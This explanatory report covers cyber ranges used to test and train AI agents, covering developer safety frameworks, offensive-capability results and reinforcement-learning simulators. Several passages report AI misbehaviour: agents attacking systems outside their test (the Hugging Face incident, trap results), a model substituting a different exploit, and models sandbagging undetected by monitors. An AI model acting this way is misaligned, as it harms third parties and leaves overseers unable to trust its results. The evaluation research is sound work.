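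Another institute could check the Zero Energy result by running the same models on a corrected copy of the range, which would show whether AISI's set-up or scoring had affected the outcome. It could also have different designers build a new network without a planted route, and see whether the models got through that too. This second check would take far more work, since Zero Energy took five months to make, but only it would reveal a weakness in how AISI and its partners design networks.

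## How have AI developers used ranges?

Government institutes can warn people about a model, but its developer usually decides whether and how to release it. Leading developers make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy that defines levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level requires. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cyber capability if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks, according to TechInformed.

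OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, and a model that meets either one reaches the top level, "Critical". The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A range mainly provides evidence about the second condition.

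The results help determine the model's level, which determines the safeguards OpenAI needs. They don't decide a release by themselves. Staff describe the safeguards in an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the protections are sufficient. The company then publishes a system card, a document that summarizes the model's tests and safeguards but leaves out details that could help attackers.

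### OpenAI's own range

In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed three cyber tests of its own: capture-the-flag puzzles, a set of known software flaws called CVE-Bench, and a cyber range. OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 series describe the range as a group of emulated networks. The model had to plan an operation, exploit common real-world weaknesses, and chain them together. One scenario involved an online retailer. The model passed a scenario by retrieving protected information, so the scoring was much like that of the capture-the-flag puzzles. In early versions of the test, OpenAI also gave models a rough plan or partly finished code to see how much help they needed.

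Scores on the puzzles were rising quickly. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by preparing for each new model as though it could reach High. The ratings soon followed:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
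| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | High, the first model that OpenAI treated this way |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for this level |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, the first model at this level |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High because it found that the model could discover vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. That ability is close to what a range measures. AISI's later result is consistent with OpenAI's finding, as the same model failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

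By September, OpenAI had stopped using the puzzles and CVE-Bench because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't list an OpenAI range among its current or retired tests, so it isn't clear when the range stopped distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. The range would probably have revealed little about Astra, because GPT-5.5, two generations older, had already completed The Last Ones.

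### What replaced it

OpenAI replaced these tests mostly with exploit-writing, which bears on the exploit condition. It used four public benchmarks and two of its own, had its experts supervise longer attacks on real software, and brought in Irregular as an outside tester. Here are some of the results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Analyse compiled programs without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
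| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that which OpenAI uses to run and contain agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | Complete a long attack with many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | The same | 27% | 59% |

CyScenarioBench is the closest of these to a range. Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios at least once but failed about four attempts in ten. It succeeded every time in Irregular's narrower tests of network attacks, so it still had trouble combining steps that it could do separately. It succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts at the narrow tests of avoiding detection.

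OpenAI had reason to distrust some of the high scores. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. On the version rebuilt with newer vulnerabilities, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The tests that OpenAI's experts supervised were the most demanding. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents with web access. They checked its work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours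 to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

### Was "Critical" the right rating?

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It delayed the release, ran more tests, and announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

The case for the rating is strong but incomplete. The exploit condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge how many are enough and how well protected a hardened system must be. Its experts describe success against two. Irregular also reports attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no success against a fully hardened target. There was even less published evidence for the intrusion condition, mainly CyScenarioBench.

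If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, it could have released the model with too little protection against serious attacks. Rating it too high would cause unnecessary delays and more refusals for people doing legitimate security work. It makes sense to accept those delays and refusals when a model has broken into a current browser without guidance.

A Critical rating also requires safeguards while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated the systems it ran on, and monitored every session in which it used tools. OpenAI had just seen the need for such safeguards in the Hugging Face incident, when agents running ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the incident and held back one large training run until 28 August.

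### The GPT-6.2 models and who can use them

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also describes them as its most capable released models for cyber tasks. If GPT-6 Astra already met the threshold, its more capable successors must meet it too, unless OpenAI changed the threshold or withdrew its earlier finding.

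AISI's tests on Zero Energy filled the main gap in the September evidence. According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support the Critical rating, particularly by showing that the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. That is almost word for word the intrusion condition. How strongly the results support it depends on whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, since it had older patches, a router fault and nobody responding to alerts. AISI's statement also covers only the two Astra models. It tested the older GPT-5.6 Sol rather than GPT-6.2 Sol, so the rating for GPT-6.2 Sol depends on OpenAI's own evidence.

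OpenAI released both models anyway, with limits on what most users can do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards for higher-risk cyber help and added checks for anyone who wants broader access. OpenAI offers a version that refuses less only to approved security users, through Daybreak, and continues to monitor them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the safeguards may get in the way of some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing.

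Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that at launch, Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for specialised security work. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and reserves Red for work such as confirming that an exploit works. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, letting a small group of testers try the advanced cyber functions before extending them to Blue.

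Range results don't show whether such limits work, because evaluators usually switch the safeguards off. OpenAI tests the safeguards separately, using requests designed to trick models into giving disallowed cyber help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If an attacker made ten independent tries against GPT-6 Astra, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, at least one would almost certainly succeed. However, one answer is rarely enough for a whole intrusion, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other filters and avoid losing the account.

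These defences can also weaken from one version to the next. According to Mowshowitz's review, OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to some such tricks and, in response, adjusted what the models refuse.

### Anthropic's network tests

Anthropic's published range tests began with networks from the Carnegie Mellon group behind MHBench, on which Claude Sonnet 4 had rarely succeeded without Incalmo.

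In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed on some of these networks without custom tools. On the replica of the Equifax network, it copied out all of the simulated personal data using only a command line on Kali Linux. It recognised the flaw behind the original breach and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. This was a real change from Sonnet 4, but the Equifax breach is one of the best documented, so the model's training data probably included a great deal about that flaw.

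In April, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had completed a private corporate range that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed on a range with industrial equipment and could not find a new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security, and AISI reached a similar conclusion.

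Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this restriction. OpenAI limited Astra on the basis of a defined cyber threshold, so outsiders can check its decision against written conditions, even if those conditions are vague. They have no equivalent test for Anthropic's decision, which was not based on such a threshold.

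The strongest models can now manage without specialised tools, but Booz Allen's harness experiment suggests that weaker ones still benefit from them. A developer that tests a model only with a plain command line may therefore underestimate what an attacker with better tools could do with it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's framework also has critical levels, each with an earlier alert threshold meant to give the company time to respond. The company's published tests have concentrated on separate skills. In 2025 it described 50 challenges chosen to cover the stages of an attack, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a result in which a Gemini model took over a whole range. Booz Allen's index doesn't show whether one can, because Gemini 3.8 refused to attack.

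Meta published an early range test in 2024 as part of CyberSecEval 3. Two of its Llama 3 models tried to attack a vulnerable Windows machine. They were good at surveying it and moderately good at spotting weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so the test is now mainly useful as a record of how much has changed in two years.

Chinese developers don't appear to have published any range tests of their own models. The public results for Kimi K3 and the GLM models come from AISI, CAISI, Booz Allen and academic researchers. The lack of published tests matters more for open-weight models like these, because their developers can't tighten access later if a model turns out to be more dangerous than they thought.

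### What developers disclose

Published tests of GPT-6 Astra alone differ widely in how much they reveal:

| Test | Who ran it | Number of attempts | Budget | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and operating system | OpenAI | Not given | Hours and number of agents, but no cost | Not given |
| CyScenarioBench, in OpenAI's card | Irregular | Not given | Cost compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given |
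| Zero Energy | AISI | 12, of which 11 ran to the end | Median time and cost | Off |

The missing number of attempts matters less for deciding whether a model has reached the Critical threshold than for estimating risk. The threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all, so a single success against the browser counts whether OpenAI tried once or 20 times. A company estimating its risk needs the success rate, which nobody can calculate from one published success.

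Safeguards also affect how test results should be interpreted. OpenAI notes that some of its published exploit results reflect what Astra can do for Daybreak Blue users, not for ordinary ones. Without such a note, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the ability or because it refused.

### Should developers grade their own models?

The main objection to these evaluations is that developers choose, run and grade the tests themselves, and decide what the thresholds mean. OpenAI changed the grading of the public benchmark SEC-bench Pro because it found that the original grader did not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. It reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, and the change was probably an improvement, but a company with that much control could also make changes that suit it.

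A developer might want to bias the results in either direction, since a low rating allows a faster release with fewer restrictions and a high one advertises the model's capability. OpenAI's rating of Astra came with a delay and extra costs, which is some evidence that the company took its own threshold seriously.

Developers also have to worry that a model will behave differently if it recognises a test. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and worries that models may deliberately do badly. In OpenAI's own experiments, when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes failures harder to trust than successes, since a model can pretend that it can't take over a network but can't easily fake a takeover.

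Outside organizations also test the models, sometimes before release. AISI finished running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy four days before OpenAI released it, and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

Outside tests can also seem to contradict the developer's own. OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations that September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right, but OpenAI's figure alone would have given readers a much more reassuring picture.

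However, outsiders depend on the developer for early access and for a version without safeguards. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so the public could not use them to question the decision beforehand. AISI also judged the model against a threshold OpenAI had written. Such a test can show that a developer applied its own rule correctly, but someone else has to decide whether the rule is a good one.

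## Can agents be trained in emulated networks?

A developer could use a range to train a model as well as to test it, because a range can check automatically whether an attack worked. Nyberg and colleagues found a handful of studies that trained agents directly on emulated networks, all of them about defenders on networks of fewer than ten hosts. Most researchers train agents in simulations, which are much faster, and only some then try them on real software.

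### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state is the current situation, an action is a move the agent can make, and a reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

Suppose a network has a web server, a file server and a domain controller. To the attacker, each host is either unknown, scanned, accessible as an ordinary user or accessible as an administrator, so the network has 4³ = 64 possible states. If the agent can scan each host, break into it or gain more rights on it, it has nine actions to choose from. Ten hosts give 30 actions and about a million states. The network in the Crate study has 37 hosts, which give 111 actions and about 2 × 10²² states. No agent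 could visit all of these states, so it has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

Now suppose the agent gets a reward only for controlling all three hosts, which takes the nine actions in one fixed order. A wrong action just wastes a turn. If an untrained agent picks actions at random and each attempt lasts 20 turns, it will succeed about once in 7,300 attempts. Failed attempts earn nothing, so the agent can't tell a good start from a bad one. If the network also has seven hosts that lead nowhere, the agent will succeed about once in 160 million attempts.

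The designer can speed up training by rewarding intermediate steps, but the agent may then learn to collect easy points and never reach the goal. Milestones in a test have the same weakness, but it matters more in training because the agent is practising whatever earns points. In *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), the agent gets a small penalty for every step and a reward only when it gains administrator access to a host with sensitive data. The simulation continues after the agent has taken the last such host, since a real attacker wouldn't know it was the last. The agent is supposed to decide when to stop, but the researchers' own agents couldn't, so the researchers ended every attempt at 20 steps.

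### NASim, CyberBattleSim and CybORG

NASim, the simulator that NASimEmu extends, comes from *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019). NASim describes each host by its operating system, services and running processes, and divides the network into segments. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that their version, NASimEmu, leaves out stolen credentials and active defenders. Its firewalls either block or allow all traffic between two segments, and an exploit works whenever the matching service is running.

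Learning was difficult even in this simplified setting. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) compared three learning methods on an extended NASim. One solved all three stages of the test, another failed them all, and the third solved only the first stage, and only in one scenario. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), a similar learner trained for 15 to 29 minutes on each of six simulated networks and solved two.

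Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), CyberBattleSim represents the network as a graph, and the attacker can connect to a host, exploit it remotely or exploit it from inside. A successful exploit can reveal credentials, which NASimEmu does not model. In the original version of CyberBattleSim, defenders could not act. Janisch and colleagues report that CyberBattleSim's developers consider it too simple for real-world use.

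CybORG, also from 2021, has both an attacker and a defender, and most work with it trains the defender. Several of the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests, are built on it. In the second, the defender has to keep an attacker away from one important server. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained its defenders on the second challenge's network for 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each. As in the Crate study, the defender can never fully expel the attacker, so the contest can't reward a defender for ending an intrusion.

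The network in the second challenge is also small and always the same. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which defenders did significantly worse on layouts they had not seen. The fourth challenge addresses part of this problem by randomising the number of hosts, their services and their initial weaknesses in every episode, while the overall layout stays stable (*Trident*, 2026).

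Attackers also have trouble with unfamiliar networks. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) found that attackers trained on one fixed version of NASim did poorly on others, while those trained on constantly changing networks did not. The agent's design also matters. Janisch and colleagues trained two agents that did about equally well on familiar kinds of network. One treated each position in its list of hosts separately, and the other applied the same rules to every host. The second did better on new layouts, with only 6 per cent as many adjustable parameters.

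Newer simulators give the defender information that is harder to use. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) supplies imitation Windows event logs instead of the network's true state. But none of these simulators contains documents to read or unfamiliar software to investigate. Ghanem (2025) complained that a number of ranges were still designed for the learning agents of the early 2020s, whereas language-model agents get stuck where those ranges lack detail.

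### From simulation to real software

An agent trained in a simulation may learn habits that work only there, a problem researchers call the reality gap. One way to measure the gap is to build the same network both as a simulation and on virtual machines, train the agent in the simulation, and then test it on the virtual machines.

CybORG's developers described a paired simulator and emulator, but Janisch and colleagues report that they never published the emulator and later stopped working on it. NASimEmu provides both. In the emulator, its agent still chooses from a list of actions, and a program translates each choice into commands for Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing tool, then converts the output back into the format the agent uses. Incalmo later divided the work between a language model and a translating program in much the same way.

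Janisch and colleagues trained an agent in the simulation, then tested it on a network of ten virtual machines, including the attacker's own and a router. The agent broke into the outermost host, got into a protected segment and recovered the sensitive data by step 17. Connections and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, which never happened in the simulation. The agent got past these failures by repeating the action, but only because a failure left its view of the network unchanged, so it tended to choose the same action again. It would have had no better response to an exploit that could never work. The published log covers a single run, so there is no success rate.

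Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attackers between simulators without retraining them. They trained an agent in CyberWheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and ran it in NetSecGame, from the Czech Technical University, with several ways of translating between the two:

| Translation | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 13.5% |
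| Written by hand | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Written by hand, plus a learned adjustment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An agent acting at random won 0.2 per cent of the time in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues stress that the learned adjustment narrowed the gap between CyberWheel and NetSecGame from 52 points to 15, but it did so by making the agent worse in CyberWheel rather than better in NetSecGame. The adjustment did help in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel than NetSecGame does. The agent won all 20 attempts there with the adjustment and none without it.

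Saika and colleagues' evidence about emulation is much weaker. They compared how often the transferred agents used each of five types of action with how often an agent on NASim's emulator did. On a scale where 0 means identical, the transferred agents scored about 0.09 and the original agent 0.11. This measure ignores the order of actions, so two agents can score as identical even though only one may break into the network. They leave full tests on emulated networks to future work.

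The Crate study gives the best numbers for transfer, though for defenders. Nyberg and colleagues trained one defender in a simulation with perfect alerts and another in a simulation with a 1 per cent chance of a false or missing alert for each kind of attack step. On the emulated network, with simulated staff at work, the second defender's average penalty was 40 per cent lower against the exploring attacker and 56 per cent lower against the one following a set route. The second simulation still had too few false alarms, because the rate on the real machines was about 3.3 per cent, and false alarms remained the agents' main weakness.

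### Training language models

A language model's training text covers networks extensively, so the model doesn't need thousands of attempts to learn that scanning comes before breaking in. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) used this knowledge to give a simpler learner a head start, by having a small defender imitate a language model before learning on its own. The approach worked reasonably well on nine further CybORG networks of 4 to 12 hosts, but on several of them an ordinary learner caught up with the language model within about 1,250 episodes.

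Other researchers train the language model itself, mostly on puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) let agents attempt puzzles from CTF-Dojo, which contains 658, and kept only the attempts that captured a flag. Training three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on just 486 successful attempts raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points on three separate collections of puzzles. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trained a model first on records of real penetration tests and then in a live environment, where it could learn from the results of its own actions.

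Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to gain higher privileges on a Linux machine, which is one stage of an intrusion on one host. They wanted a model small enough for organisations to run themselves, because security work often involves data they can't send to an outside provider.

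The reinforcement-learning systems listed in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* were also trained on puzzles or simulations. No one appears to have published a study that trained a language model on emulated networks of several hosts and then measured its improvement on networks it hadn't trained on, though developers may have done this privately. We therefore don't know how much such training would help or what it would cost.

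Researchers could train an agent on the 5,541 records of attacks that *RangeFactory* collected from its 1,148 networks. About a fifth are demonstrations by an agent with instructions for every step, and the rest are attempts by Kimi-K3 without those instructions. Half of the records end in full compromise, a fifth in partial progress and the rest in no progress. Each record marks when the agent reached each objective, so a model could learn from the point at which a failed attempt went wrong. The paper checks the quality of the records but does not train a model on them.

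### Why slow resets matter more in training

Training can take thousands of attempts, while a test may take a dozen, and each attempt has to start from a clean network. The Crate defenders learned from two million simulated steps. In the emulated network they acted at most once every 30 seconds, so the same number of steps would have taken at least 694 days. At 240 steps per two-hour attempt, that is about 8,300 attempts, and the half-hour wait after each reset would have added another 174 days, whereas the test took only about two weeks. Training on a hundred copies of the network at once would cut the time to about nine days but require 3,700 virtual machines.

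NASimEmu's simulator, by comparison, ran two million steps in about an hour on two processor cores. A stripped-down version of Jankowski's simulator runs 250,000 steps a second.

Language models may need fewer attempts, but each takes longer. Collecting 486 successful attempts on a range like Zero Energy, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost, would take about 7,500 range-hours and cost $82,000 in model use. Half-hour resets would add only 3 per cent to the time. On a five-minute exercise, the same resets would take up most of the time, and the expensive chips that run the model could sit idle during each one. Slow resets therefore push researchers towards containers or puzzles.

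*False Prophets* (2026) describes attempts to replace virtual machines with language models that predict what a terminal would display after each command, so an agent can practise without running anything. One such model, Qwen-AgentWorld, was released in June 2026. These models can imitate almost any system and don't need to be reset, but their predictions are less reliable than a virtual machine's output. This creates another form of the reality gap, because if a model wrongly predicts that an exploit works, the agent learns to rely on an attack that would fail on a real system.

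### Can the same range train and test a model?

A model trained on a range may succeed there from memory, as it may on the published training labs. The evaluator has to test it on other networks that are different enough that it can't rely on memory.

Each attack route in *RangeFactory*'s collection appears in four networks of different sizes, so a random split can put the same route in both the training and test sets. If a developer trains on a random 80 per cent of the networks and tests on the rest, the model will already have trained on the same route in a network of another size for 99 per cent of the test networks (1 − 0.2³). Keeping all four versions of a route on the same side of the split would fix that. But the routes also share vulnerabilities, each of which appears about four times on average, so the model would still have practised many of the individual break-ins. For a stricter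 test, the developer could hold back whole vulnerabilities, but would then have to discard every route that combines held-back vulnerabilities with ones used in training.

Generators make the problem harder to detect. Dreadnode offers networks and sample attack paths from its commercial generator, *Worlds*, for both training and evaluation. An evaluator can generate new networks and keep them secret, but a model trained on thousands of others from the same program may have learned where the program tends to put things. A high score would then show only that the model is good at that generator's networks. An evaluator who wants an independent result needs a range from different designers and needs the developer to disclose what the model trained on.

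### Should researchers release these environments?

Defenders have the most obvious need for these training environments, because much of this research trains programs to stop intrusions, and those programs need attacks to practise against. Publishing the environments also lets others check the results. Otherwise, small research groups and companies without a range of their own would depend on whatever the largest developers chose to report.

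But an environment that trains a defender can usually train an attacker too. In NetForge RL, the two improve by playing against each other, so training produces both. Anyone could use a released range to train an open-weight model in private, and releasing a range also makes it unreliable as a future test.

The danger of a release depends heavily on what it contains. A policy trained in NASim or CybORG chooses among abstract moves and can't attack anything without further software. NASimEmu supplies that software, but only for five services and one Linux flaw, all from 2016 or earlier. A generator that comes with hundreds of working attack procedures would save an attacker much more effort.

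*RangeFactory* compromises by using only publicly known vulnerabilities and by separating the test material from the attack instructions and complete records, which are released only for research and under controls. This keeps the most useful training data from casual users, but it would not stop a capable group for long, because anyone who has the networks can collect new records by letting a model attack them. Kimi-K3 has already completed many of the routes without the instructions, and the automatic checks used for testing would also identify its successful attempts for training.
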